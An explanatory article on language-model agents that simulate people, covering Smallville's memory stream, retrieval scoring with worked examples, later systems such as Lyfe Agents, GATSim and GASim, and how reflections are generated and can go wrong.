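# Memory, Reflection and Self-Questioning in Language-Model Agents That Simulate People

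## What a simulated person is made of

A simulated person is a computer program that repeatedly asks a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, what one particular person would say or do next. Researchers call such a program an agent. Besides the model, an agent usually has a description of the person, a written record of what has happened to them so far, and a routine that picks which parts of that record to show the model. Researchers have used agents to fill game worlds with characters, to guess how a particular person would answer a survey, and to study how news or opinions move through a population. A simulation of a group or society whose members are agents is called a generative social simulation. The best-known agent design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023) by Park, Morris and colleagues, a joint project of Stanford University and Google.

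### The model and its prompt

A language model works on text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). The computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text that a user or a program supplies at the start is called the prompt. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I went to the", which can continue with "market" or "beach".

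The probabilities come from training on an enormous amount of human writing, which is why these models can imitate people at all. Most of them then go through instruction tuning, a further round of training on commands paired with suitable responses, so that the model follows the instructions in a prompt instead of just continuing the text. The agents that Park and colleagues built rarely turned down a suggestion and talked rather formally. One simulated wife would end conversations with her husband by saying "It was good talking to you as always." The researchers tentatively blamed instruction tuning for both tendencies.

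A bigger problem is that a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Suppose the program gives the model the time of day and the background of Klaus Mueller, a college student in the same study, and asks what he should do now. Klaus eats lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30, and again at 1:00. Each answer is sensible on its own, but the 12:30 prompt doesn't include the lunch at noon.

In all but short simulations, the program has to choose which memories go into each prompt, a step that researchers call retrieval. Including everything that has happened works for one lunch, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a few days of simulated life overflowed the windows of 2023. Park and colleagues add that a complete record can also distract the model. Windows are much larger now, but *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity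 Gap*, a critical review by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025, updated October 2026), still describes long simulations whose histories outgrow them.

Agents usually use embeddings to choose memories by topic. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The embedding of a question about revising for a chemistry test is therefore more similar to the embeddings of memories about the teacher than to those of memories about breakfast. The agents in the 2023 study choose memories by combining this similarity with how recent and how important each memory is.

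### Smallville

Park and colleagues put 25 agents in Smallville, a cartoon village in the style of the computer game The Sims, for two simulated days. The village had a cafe, a bar, a park, a school, a college dorm, shops and houses. The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT that is very weak by the standards of late 2026. The run still took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. The researchers expected the basic design to outlast the model.

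Every agent starts from a persona, a fixed description of the simulated person that goes into the prompt. The persona of John Lin, an agent in Smallville, is a single paragraph. He runs the pharmacy counter at the Willow Market, loves helping people, lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory, and likes to talk about local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The program splits this paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories. As he gains memories, it regenerates the short self-description in his prompts, so his persona can change over time, unlike a strictly fixed one.

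Three other residents appear in later examples. Isabella Rodriguez works at Hobbs Cafe and starts out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party there. Maria Lopez, a regular at the cafe, has a crush on Klaus. Sam Moore is running for mayor. The researchers supplied these starting facts and left the rest to the agents, including who hears about the party and who decides to come.

When researchers write that Klaus eats lunch, they mean that the program outputs a sentence saying so and the game draws the result. In a footnote, Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters and deny that such wording implies genuine agency.

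### The action loop

At each step of the game clock, every agent goes through the same cycle of perceiving, storing, retrieving, planning and acting. The game server sends the agent whatever lies within a preset visual range, and the program turns this into plain sentences, such as "there is a stove in the kitchen." The program saves each perceived event as a sentence, called an observation, in the memory stream, a time-stamped list of everything the agent has perceived, concluded and planned. Two or three times a simulated day, it also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, called reflections, and saves them in the same list.

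One afternoon at 4:56, John is home early and sees Eddy taking a short walk. The program stores that observation and searches John's memory stream with two queries, one about his relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. The model summarizes the results in a statement that Eddy is John's son, has been working on a composition for class, and likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. The program then gives the model a prompt with John's self-description, the time, the observation, this summary, and the question of whether and how John should react. The model generates the suggestion that John could ask about the composition. The program rewrites John's plan from that minute onward and prompts the model for his opening line. Eddy's agent then runs its own retrieval and replies that the walks help him clear his head.

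Planning keeps Klaus from eating extra lunches. At the start of each day, the program gives the model the agent's self-description and a summary of the previous day, and prompts it for a plan in five to eight broad strokes. The program then has the model break these into hour-long pieces, and those into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's plan to compose from 1:00 to 5:00 in the afternoon becomes a series of small steps, including a snack at 4:00 and tidying his desk at 4:50. Each entry has a place, a starting time and a duration, and the program stores the plan in the memory stream like any other memory. With a plan, Klaus has lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon, works on his paper in the library at 1:00 and walks in the park at 3:00. At 12:30, the model only has to determine whether something Klaus has just observed justifies a change, instead of inventing an activity from scratch.

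To make an agent act, the program has to turn a sentence into an event in the game. It asks the model to choose a suitable place from those the agent knows, then a room, and so on down to a single spot, and an ordinary path-finding algorithm walks the character there. If Isabella makes an espresso, the program also asks the model what happens to the coffee machine, and the machine's status changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Much of what is possible in Smallville therefore depends on the model's guesses. In stricter systems such as Concordia, a software library for building these simulations, an agent only proposes an action, and a separate component checks whether it is feasible before applying its consequences.

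Other designs use similar parts. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the typical agent as a profile (the survey's word for the persona), a memory, a planning module and a set of actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls all the code around the model the harness. Because the harness comes in separate pieces, researchers can remove one and measure what changes, an experiment known as an ablation. When Park and colleagues cut off access to reflections, then plans, then observations, human judges found the agents' answers less convincing at every step.

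### Soar, ACT-R and the hand-written rule

The loop is decades older than language models. Game designers and AI researchers had long wanted "believable agents", characters that give an illusion of life, and mostly built them from hand-written rules, as in The Sims. The more ambitious attempts used cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a mind in software. The basic unit of these architectures is the production rule, which pairs a condition with an action. Sumers and colleagues reproduce the example of a thermostat from a 1972 book by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. If the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off, the thermostat turns on the furnace.

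Soar, first built in 1982 (*Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, 2019), does this on a larger scale. Its working memory holds the current situation and goals, and its long-term memory has separate stores for rules, facts and past experiences. In each cycle, Soar compares its rules with working memory, uses the matching ones to propose and rank possible actions, and carries out the best. ACT-R has a similar structure, but its main aim is to model human thinking, while Soar's is to build capable general agents (Laird, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, 2022). Both attach an activation value to memories, which rises with recent and frequent use and estimates how likely a memory is to be useful again. Smallville's preference for recently used memories serves a similar purpose with a cruder calculation.

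Soar agents flew simulated aircraft in combat training and played first-person shooters. They could not handle an open-ended village, because somebody had to write the rules in advance and describe the domain in logical terms. A language model removes that work, since it produces some response to any situation that can be described in text. But nobody can read the model's billions of parameters to find the reason for Klaus's lunch, the way anyone can read the thermostat's rule to see why the furnace came on.

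### Rule-based and generative simulation

Social scientists face the same trade-off with whole societies. An agent-based model simulates each individual separately, using rules for how individuals respond to their surroundings, and large-scale patterns emerge from their interactions. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) illustrates this with a flock of starlings. No bird leads, each one responds to its neighbours, and programmers in the 1980s found that they could reproduce the flock's movement by simulating the individual birds. In social science the method goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose models of the early 1970s produced segregated neighbourhoods from individuals' preferences about who lives near them.

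In a rule-based social simulation, the researcher specifies how the agents behave, whereas in a generative one the researcher writes personas and prompts, and a language model generates their behaviour. No code in Smallville, for example, specifies how an invitation spreads from Isabella to Maria to Klaus. This partly answers an old complaint about agent-based models, that agents following simple rules are poor stand-ins for people.

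Agent-based models have long been criticised as hard to check against reality, and using language models as the agents makes this harder. In a rule-based model, a critic can inspect a rule, change a threshold and see whether the result holds. Taillandier and colleagues point out that with language-model agents, much of the equivalent specification is in the model's parameters. Rule-based agents can also be run many times under different settings on an ordinary processor, while the price of language-model calls can make the same exercise unaffordable.

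A simulation can combine language models with fixed rules. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models make only the strategic decisions, such as where to invest and what to regulate, while the rules run the market and calculate the scores.

### Three uses, and the evidence each one needs

Some simulated people are fictional characters made for games, role-play or training, like those in Smallville. Klaus, a Smallville character, isn't a real person, so there is no fact about what he would do at 1 o'clock. The sensible test is believability, meaning how convincing human judges find the behaviour. Taillandier and colleagues consider language-model agents valuable for serious games by this standard, but regard precise quantitative forecasting with the same unconstrained agents as methodologically unsupported.

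Other agents stand in for particular real people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They then gave a model each transcript and told it to answer as that person. The transcripts average 6,491 words, short enough to fit whole in the prompt, so these agents need no retrieval. The person's own answers are the correct ones, so the natural measure is individual accuracy, or how often the agent's answers match them. People do not always answer the same way twice, so the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and used their consistency as a realistic benchmark.

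A model of a population does not need to link its simulated people to real individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no interviews and no individual training records. It measures accuracy by total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. On questions held out from training, the distance was 0.0449, or about 4.5 answers in a hundred, compared with 0.0556 for using the national figure. If the simulated people also influence one another, the simulation needs more than a good match to one survey. It needs operational validity, meaning that its output matches the real system closely enough for the intended purpose.

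Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would answer yes to a question. If every simulated agent answers yes, the simulation matches 60% of the individuals but shows a unanimous population, with a total variation distance of 0.40 from the real distribution. If the simulation instead assigns 60 yeses and 40 noes at random, it reproduces the distribution exactly, but on average only 52% of agents match their own person (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

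The same gap appears in real data. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested agents built from real respondents' earlier survey answers. The agents often gave the right answer but captured little of how respondents differed from one another. Averaged over 17 tasks, their accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0% depending on the language model. But on individual questions, the correlation between the agents' answers and the people's was mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks it was no better than a random baseline.

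## Memory: what is stored and what is recalled

The memory stream of a Smallville resident is a plain list that grows all day. Park and colleagues call each entry a memory object, whether it is an observation, a reflection or a plan. Each memory object consists of a sentence in ordinary English and the times when the program created it and last retrieved it. After a morning at Hobbs Cafe, Isabella's list might record that she was setting out the pastries, that Maria was studying for a chemistry test over coffee, that the two of them were talking about the Valentine's Day party, and that the refrigerator was empty.

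A resident's memory is a file that the program keeps outside the language model. Its first entries are phrases from the resident's persona. The program includes the persona in its prompts but leaves out most of the file, because the context window has no room for it. Memory is also separate from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training before the simulation began. All 25 residents run on the same weights, so they have the same general knowledge, and nothing that happens in the village changes it. Residents such as Klaus and Isabella differ only in the text that the program puts into their prompts.

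A long list of memories can be summarized to fit into a short prompt. Park and colleagues give an example in which someone asks Isabella what she is passionate about these days. When the prompt contains a summary of all her experiences, the model gives a bland answer about collaborating on events and keeping a cafe clean and organized. With only the memories relevant to the question, it mentions making people feel welcome, planning events, and the Valentine's Day party. The full summary is probably dull because most of what happens in a cafe is routine.

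### The retrieval score

When the program needs memories, it scores the entries in the list against a query, which can be a question someone has asked or a description of what the agent has just seen. The score combines recency, importance and relevance.

A memory's recency score is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved it. The score falls slowly, to 0.89 after a day and to one half after about 138 hours, nearly three times the length of the Smallville run. A memory that the program retrieves often keeps a high score however old it is, while the score of one it doesn't retrieve keeps falling.

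When the program creates a memory, the language model rates its importance as a whole number from 1 to 10, before the event has had any consequences. The program prompts the model to rate how poignant the memory is likely to be, with brushing teeth and making the bed as examples of a 1, and a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated cleaning up a room at 2 and asking a crush out on a date at 8.

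Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query. Each embedding is a vector, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Since these numbers come on different scales, the program applies min-max scaling. It replaces each value x with (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values among the memories it is scoring. The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The program then computes

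score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

with all three weights set to 1, and puts the top-ranked memories into the prompt, as many as fit.

Suppose someone asks a resident, "Who is running for mayor?" and the list has only three memories. The resident heard about Sam's candidacy yesterday, chatted about the party five hours ago, and had a late breakfast an hour ago. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the raw value followed by the scaled value.

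| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's candidacy | 30 | 0.860 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Breakfast | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Party chat | 5 | 0.975 → 0.85 | 6 → 1.00 | 0.72 → 0.20 | 2.05 |

The party chat ranks first, ahead of the only memory that answers the question.

The raw recency values, 0.86 for the candidacy and 0.995 for breakfast, differ by only 0.135, which would hardly matter in a plain sum. But they are the lowest and highest in the list, so scaling turns them into 0 and 1, and the difference becomes a full point. Scaling also turns a 0.10 gap in relevance into a full point, because it gives a small spread the same weight as a large one. Even without scaling, if the program divided importance by 10 and added up the raw values, the party chat would still score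 higher, 2.30 to 2.16, because it is more recent and more poignant.

The ranking also depends on what else is in the list, so adding an irrelevant memory can reverse the order of two others. For example, a fact from the persona that the program last retrieved 48 hours ago, with importance 3 and similarity 0.71, would score only 0.50. But it would be the oldest entry, so the scaled recency of the candidacy would rise from 0 to 0.36. The candidacy would then score 2.16, ahead of the party chat at 2.11.

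In a real run, the list is much longer and the prompt has room for more than one memory, so the candidacy would often be included even when it doesn't rank first. It is left out when enough recent or dramatic memories rank above it, which becomes more likely as the list grows.

Changing the weights is the easiest repair. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the score for programs that write code, and gives recency a weight of 0.5, importance 2 and relevance 3. With those weights, the candidacy in the three-memory example scores 4.60 and the party chat 3.03. The formula also needs a rule for when all the memories have the same value, because it would otherwise divide by zero. *Measure Before You Manage* uses 0.5 in that case, and Mesa-LLM, a library for agent-based models, also uses the midpoint (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*).

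According to Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memories still use some version of the basic method. For example, *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025), which simulates travellers in Toulouse, ranks memories by a weighted sum of scaled scores, with recency decaying exponentially.

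### Poignant or useful?

The importance rating measures how poignant an event is, but the program uses it to estimate what will be worth recalling. News that a neighbour is running for mayor isn't very poignant, yet an agent needs it when someone asks about the election.

Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, compared such ratings with human choices. Over four weeks, eight software engineers steered Smallville-type agents through 30 simulated social events, two or three agents at a time. At each step, GPT-4o generated three candidate outputs and ranked them, and the engineer picked one or wrote a better one. For importance ratings, the engineer's choice matched the model's top-ranked candidate only 29.3% of the time, slightly below the roughly 33% expected from random picking and the lowest rate among the six types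 of output studied. For the questions that prompt an agent's reflections, the match was 51.4%.

Only one engineer judged each step, and the engineers assessed whether an output was feasible and helped the agent towards its goal, rather than its poignancy. Still, the result gives little reason to trust the model's ratings as a guide to what an agent will need. Gao and colleagues warn that bad ratings could place irrelevant memories above essential ones, causing agents to forget arrangements they have made.

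*Measure Before You Manage* drops poignancy and has the model rate how relevant an item will be to the rest of the programming task. Van Duijn and colleagues, who work on simulated people, point out that the 2023 score treats praise and criticism alike if both are equally recent, relevant and important, whereas people remember bad experiences more strongly than good ones. In their case study, the program gives negative memories a higher importance when it creates them. This should make an agent's memory more like a person's, but it wouldn't help with the question about the mayor.

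### Recall errors in Smallville

Park and colleagues interviewed the residents after two simulated days and found several kinds of memory error. Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard about Sam's candidacy, but when asked about the local election he answered, "I haven't been following the election too closely." The memory was in his list but not in the prompt, as in the worked example.

When asked about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, the agent Tom Moreno wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party if it was happening. The program had retrieved his memory of that plan but not his memory of hearing about the party. It scores each memory separately, so it may retrieve only one of two memories that need each other to make sense.

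The other errors added information instead of losing it. Isabella correctly confirmed that Sam was running, then said that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which the two of them had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*. The model filled a gap with training data about the 18th-century economist of the same name, so better retrieval alone might not have prevented this error.

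Park and colleagues report that agents rarely made up knowledge entirely. Of 453 answers about whether one resident knew of another, six (1.3%) were hallucinated. By the end of the run, eight agents knew about the candidacy and thirteen about the party, counting Sam and Isabella. The researchers checked each claim by finding the relevant conversation in the memory stream. Forgetting is harder to count, because an agent that says no may never have heard the news, or the news may be in its memory stream but the program failed to retrieve it.

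The question about the mayor names its subject, but many everyday decisions depend on a memory that nobody has asked about. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests this by giving AI assistants a fact, such as a user's tree-nut allergy, and running 38 more sessions before the fact is needed. Most of the memory systems recalled the fact almost perfectly when asked for it directly. But one system that recalled the allergy on request then recommended macarons, which are made with almonds. When a request depended on the fact only indirectly, the fact reached the prompt in 0.8–5.6% of runs with one embedding model and 2.4–12.0% with another.

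A search by similarity can miss relevant memories, since a request for a dessert doesn't look much like a sentence about an allergy. Similarly, a simulated villager choosing a place for lunch might not recall a quarrel with the cafe's owner.

### Lyfe Agents, GATSim and GASim

Later simulations have changed nearly every part of this design, often to save money. In Smallville, each importance rating requires a call to the language model, in addition to the calls for plans, reactions and dialogue. In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) built characters that could talk to human players in real time and that retrieved memories by embedding similarity alone.

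Their main change is to what the program stores. A background process keeps a running summary of recent events that emphasizes whatever is new or matters to the agent's goal. These summaries collect in a short-term store. When it fills up, the program groups similar summaries, has the model condense each group, and moves the results to a long-term store. It also deletes older memories whose embeddings closely resemble those of new ones. A week of breakfasts would be reduced to roughly one. Because the model condenses one topic at a time, this avoids the bland overall summary that Isabella's agent struggled with. However, such an agent would have little information to draw on if someone asked how often it eats at the cafe.

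Kaiya and colleagues tested the design on a murder mystery. Francesco has killed his business rival Ahmed, and Dmitri saw Francesco running away with a bloody knife. But Dmitri was Ahmed's romantic rival, so his word is suspect, and some of the other characters defend Francesco. A police officer has to identify the killer by talking to people. Even in the most confusing version, with nine agents, the officer identified Francesco as the main suspect more than 60% of the time after 15 minutes. Agents that kept one plain list of memories, with no summarizing or forgetting, did worse in groups of three, six and nine. Those agents lacked the separate stores, the summaries and the deletions all at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped.

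The study also followed Dmitri's testimony through the group, and separately estimated how likely an agent was to hear it, store it and retrieve it when questioned. The testimony could be lost at any of these steps, and interviews like those in Smallville would not show which. The agents cost about $0.50 each per hour of real time, which Kaiya and colleagues estimate is 30 to 100 times cheaper than the 2023 design.

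*GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025) simulates people getting around a city, where the useful memory is often about a particular road at a particular hour. Each memory is therefore also labelled with keywords, the places it concerns and the period it covers. The program searches by keywords, by embeddings, and by place and time, and adds recency and importance to the score in each search.

The keyword search uses the Jaccard coefficient, the number of keywords that the query and the memory share, divided by the number of different keywords in both together:

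|K_q ∩ K_m| / |K_q ∪ K_m|

Suppose the question about the mayor has the keywords "mayor" and "election", and the memory of the candidacy has "Sam", "mayor" and "election". The coefficient is 2/3. For a party chat with the keywords "party" and "Isabella", it is 0. These two scores separate the memories much more clearly than similarities of 0.80 and 0.72.

GATSim scores places and times separately, dividing the size of the overlap between the two sets by the size of the smaller set, |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|), and then multiplies the two scores. A memory of a traffic jam on one avenue from 8:00 to 9:00 gets a full score for a trip along that avenue from 8:15 to 8:30 and zero for the same trip in the evening.

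GATSim's memories fade at a similar speed to Smallville's. Liu and colleagues recommend multiplying recency by 0.90 or 0.95 per day, and Smallville's 0.995 per hour works out to 0.89 per day. At 0.90, a memory's recency falls to 0.48 after a week and 0.04 after a month. Each GATSim memory also has an expiry date, and more important memories expire later.

Better search does not correct false memories, however. On the first simulated day, one GATSim agent reflected that an avenue was consistently congested during the morning commute, although it had never used that road. If the program stores such a reflection with the right place and time, GATSim's search is well suited to retrieving it before every morning trip. Park and colleagues foresaw a deliberate version of this problem, which they call memory hacking, where someone persuades an agent that something happened when it did not.

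*GASim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 social media users. At each step, 100 of them run on a language model, and a faster numerical method updates the opinions of the rest. In HiSim, an earlier system used for comparison, the language model also helps choose memories by judging how important and urgent they are. GASim chooses memories without the language model, using a network of memories.

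Each node in the network is a message that the agent has seen, together with an opinion value from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). The program links each message to the ones most similar to it. The strength of a link is

wᵢⱼ = oᵢ · oⱼ · cos(mᵢ, mⱼ)

where o is the opinion value and m the embedding of the message. Two messages with opinions of 0.9 and 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 have a link of about 0.50. If one of them is neutral, the link is 0.

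Retrieval starts with a direct match between the query and each message. This gives a list of scores, f₀, from the similarity of the content and a bonus for closely matching keywords. The program then looks for adjusted scores f that make the following sum small:

λ₁‖f − f₀‖² + λ₂ fᵀLf + λ₃‖f‖²

The first term keeps the scores close to the direct match. The second term, which uses a matrix L built from the links, grows when strongly linked messages have very different scores. The third discourages very high scores for a few messages. A correction to L handles the negative links between opposing opinions. Solving this exactly would be slow for a large network, so the program approximates the solution by repeatedly passing scores along the links. A message can then score higher because related messages match the query, which might have helped Tom recall both halves of the party.

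For 10,000 agents over 30 steps, the part of the simulation that runs on the language model took 19 minutes instead of 316. The simulated opinions also followed real ones more closely. On a dataset of posts about Donald Trump and alleged Russian interference in the 2016 election, the correlation between the simulated and real opinion curves was 0.426. When Zhou and colleagues restored HiSim's memory, the correlation fell to 0.294, and the average deviation from the real curve rose from 0.070 to 0.077. This result covers only one topic, and the memory affects only the 100 agents that run on the language model. Replacing the numerical method used for all the other agents lowered the correlation much more, to −0.099.

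GASim's network is designed to favour messages with strong opinions over neutral ones. Zhou and colleagues justify this on the grounds that such messages have more influence on how agents interact. The retrieval step therefore assumes something about the phenomenon the simulation is meant to study.

### Retrieval against the whole history

Leading models can now take in a million tokens or more, enough to fit many simulated histories in full. If the program included everything, Rajiv's prompt would contain the candidacy. Agents built from two-hour interviews already have the whole transcript in the prompt.

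The evidence on whether giving the model the full history beats retrieval is mixed, and most of it comes from chatbots answering questions about long conversations. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared the full history with a memory system that extracts short facts and retrieves the 20 closest to each question. On LongMemEval, where conversations run to about 100,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with the extracted facts. On LoCoMo, it answered 92.9% and 57.7% correctly. The gap was much smaller on PersonaMem v2, which tests knowledge of a user's stable traits and preferences, at 69.8% against 62.5%. The memory system reduced each 100,000-token conversation to fewer than 3,000 tokens of facts, so some loss of detail was to be expected.

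Wang (2026) found the opposite in *Less Context, More Accuracy*. The model answered 83.6% of LongMemEval questions correctly with a retrieved selection of about 9,600 tokens, but 73.2% with the full history of about 79,000 tokens. Adding the full history back to the extracted facts gave 83.4%, so the extra text did not improve accuracy. Wang's explanation is that irrelevant material distracts the model.

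The two studies differ in what they retrieved and which models answered, which helps reconcile their results. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit retrieved about 1,000 tokens per question, all of them extracted facts. Wang retrieved more than nine times as much, including session summaries and passages of the original conversation, and warns that facts alone lose needed detail. When Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit gave GPT-5-mini the full history, it did about as well as Wang's retrieval system, but a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored only 48.2% on LongMemEval with the full history. So a good selection can match or beat the full history, at least with a model that handles long texts badly, but a poor selection loses a great deal.

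Scores from different studies are a weak basis for ranking memory systems. On LoCoMo, Zhou and colleagues report 71.6% for GASim's memory and 66.0% for the commercial system Zep, whereas *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists Zep at 75.1%. The amount of retrieved text can matter more than the design. In a test on scientific papers, Sheverev and colleagues found that Graphiti, the software behind Zep, clearly outperformed the other systems when it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When it was limited to about 30,000 characters, it ranked last, and a simple search through chunks of text ranked first.

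Cost is a stronger argument for retrieval. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculate that, with a history of 100,000 tokens, a memory system becomes cheaper than resending the history after about ten questions, even with providers' discount for repeated text. An agent in a village can easily make ten calls in a simulated morning. But their calculation treats building the memory as a one-time expense, and for an agent that is constantly observing things, that expense continues.

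A model given a complete record also has to work out which facts are current each time it uses them. Sheverev and colleagues give the example of a user who moves from Berlin to Lisbon. A memory system has to decide whether to overwrite the old fact, keep both with dates, or forget it, while a full history contains both cities. *Agent Zero Memory* gets 95.6% on LongMemEval, which includes such changes, so retrieval systems can handle many of them when someone asks about the facts directly. Using the facts unprompted is harder. Sheverev and colleagues note that systems with nearly perfect recall can drop to 40–60% when a task such as planning depends on the same facts.

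Another reason not to show the model everything is that the people it simulates forget things. A human neighbour who had heard about Sam's candidacy a day earlier and paid no attention might well have answered as Rajiv did. An agent with its entire life in the prompt may repeat a passing remark from weeks ago word for word, which few people could do. Retrieval and expiry dates let a researcher decide how much an agent forgets, but making it forget the same things a person would is much harder. LongMemEval and LoCoMo can't measure whether it does, because they count every forgotten fact as an error.

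## Reflection: drawing general conclusions from memories

By the end of a day in Smallville, Klaus's memory stream contains many observations about books, notes and the library, but none about how much he cares about his research. That general conclusion has to come from a reflection.

### The 2023 procedure, step by step

The program adds up the importance ratings of the events an agent has recently perceived and starts a round of reflection when the sum exceeds 150, so an agent reflects more often when its day is eventful. Reaching that point would take 76 events rated 2, the model's rating for cleaning up a room, but only 19 events rated 8, its rating for asking a crush out on a date.

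To start Klaus's round of reflection, the program gives the model his 100 latest records, which might show that he is reading a book on gentrification, that he is talking to a librarian about his project, and that a desk in the library is empty. It prompts the model for the three "most salient high-level questions" that it can answer from the records. The model generates questions such as what topic Klaus is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.

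The program then searches the memory stream, using each question as a query and the usual retrieval score. The evidence can therefore be older than the 100 records used to generate the question, and it can include earlier reflections. The program numbers the retrieved memories and prompts the model for five "high-level insights", each followed by the numbers of the memories that support it. One insight is that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification", for which the model cites memories 1, 2, 8 and 15.

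Finally, the program saves each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to the memories that the model cited. Each round can add up to 15 new memories, five for each of three questions. The program ranks these reflections alongside all other memories when it chooses what to include in a prompt. Reflection also makes the older memories it draws on easier to retrieve again, because the program measures recency from a memory's last retrieval.

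The evidence for a new reflection can include earlier reflections. In the example prompt that Park and colleagues print, statement 2, that Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification, is an earlier reflection. The citations linking reflections to their evidence form a reflection tree, with observations as the leaves and more abstract statements towards the top. Strictly speaking, it is a network, since one observation can support several reflections.

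### Wolfgang or Maria

Park and colleagues illustrate the value of reflection by asking Klaus which of the people he knows he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he picks Wolfgang Schulz, his neighbour in the college dorm, whom he has met more often than anyone else. They have met only in passing, but a list of separate encounters gives the model little basis for choosing except how many there are.

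With reflections, Klaus picks Maria. The model has inferred from the hours he has spent on his project that he is passionate about research. It has also inferred that Maria works hard on research in a different field, so the two have an interest in common. No single observation contains this shared interest. A search for memories related to the question would probably miss a memory of an afternoon in the library, but a saved sentence about what Klaus and Maria share is much closer to the question.

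In another example, Maria's agent is asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without reflections, she answers that she doesn't know what he likes, although they have interacted many times. With reflections, she suggests books or software for composing, because he is interested in mathematical music composition.

The researchers chose both examples to illustrate a point, and many real students would choose the person next door. The ablation experiment is better evidence, because human judges found agents with reflections more convincing.

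### Summaries, plans and step-by-step reasoning

Unlike a summary, which restates its source in fewer words, a reflection starts from a question, uses only the memories relevant to that question, and can end in a statement that none of them contains. The Smallville program deletes nothing when it adds a reflection, so the memory stream gets longer.

Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, nevertheless see reflection as summarization. They describe the three questions as extremely short summaries of the 100 records, and compare the insights to the related-work section of a scientific paper, which condenses several sources and cites them. The comparison fits the form of the output well. But they also count retrieval, and even an agent's choice of where to walk, as summarization. Used that broadly, the term doesn't distinguish statements that the records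 contain from statements that go beyond them. The difference matters because a reflection can be false even if every record it cites is true, which is not possible for a faithful summary.

A reflection can be false because it is a claim about how things are. A plan only sets out what the agent will do, so if Klaus gives up a plan to work at his desk all morning, the plan wasn't false.

Many programs also have a model reason step by step before it answers a question, which can produce the same kind of conclusion. Reflection differs because the program saves the conclusion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reflection as reading from the memory of specific events, working in the context window, and writing only the general conclusion to long-term memory. If the model wrongly concludes that Klaus and Wolfgang are close friends, the mistake affects one answer when the program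 discards the reasoning, but a saved conclusion can affect every later prompt that includes it.

### Inference, compression or invention?

"Klaus is dedicated to his research" is an inference about his motives, whereas "Klaus has spent a lot of time on his paper" would only summarize his records. The same records would fit a student who finds the topic dull but has a deadline, and Park and colleagues mention elsewhere that Klaus has a deadline coming up. The inference is plausible, but the procedure has no step for checking the alternative explanation.

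Some of the evidence that Klaus is dedicated is itself interpretation. The example observation records only that he is reading a book on gentrification. His enjoyment first appears in a reflection, and the model then cites that enjoyment as a sign of dedication. Each step adds only a little, but both make him seem more committed than the observation shows.

It is harder to say whether the conclusion is also an invention, because there is no real Klaus to compare it with. Once the program has saved the conclusion, the prompt for Klaus's next daily plan may include it, and the model is then likely to generate more hours in the library, which helps make the conclusion true. This is a reasonable way to develop a game character. But if the agent represented a real student, the same conclusion would be a hypothesis about that student, and the agent's later hours in the library would not be evidence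 for it.

Reflections can also be made up. The GATSim agent that reflected on constant congestion along an avenue had never used that avenue, so it had no experience of its own to summarize or infer from.

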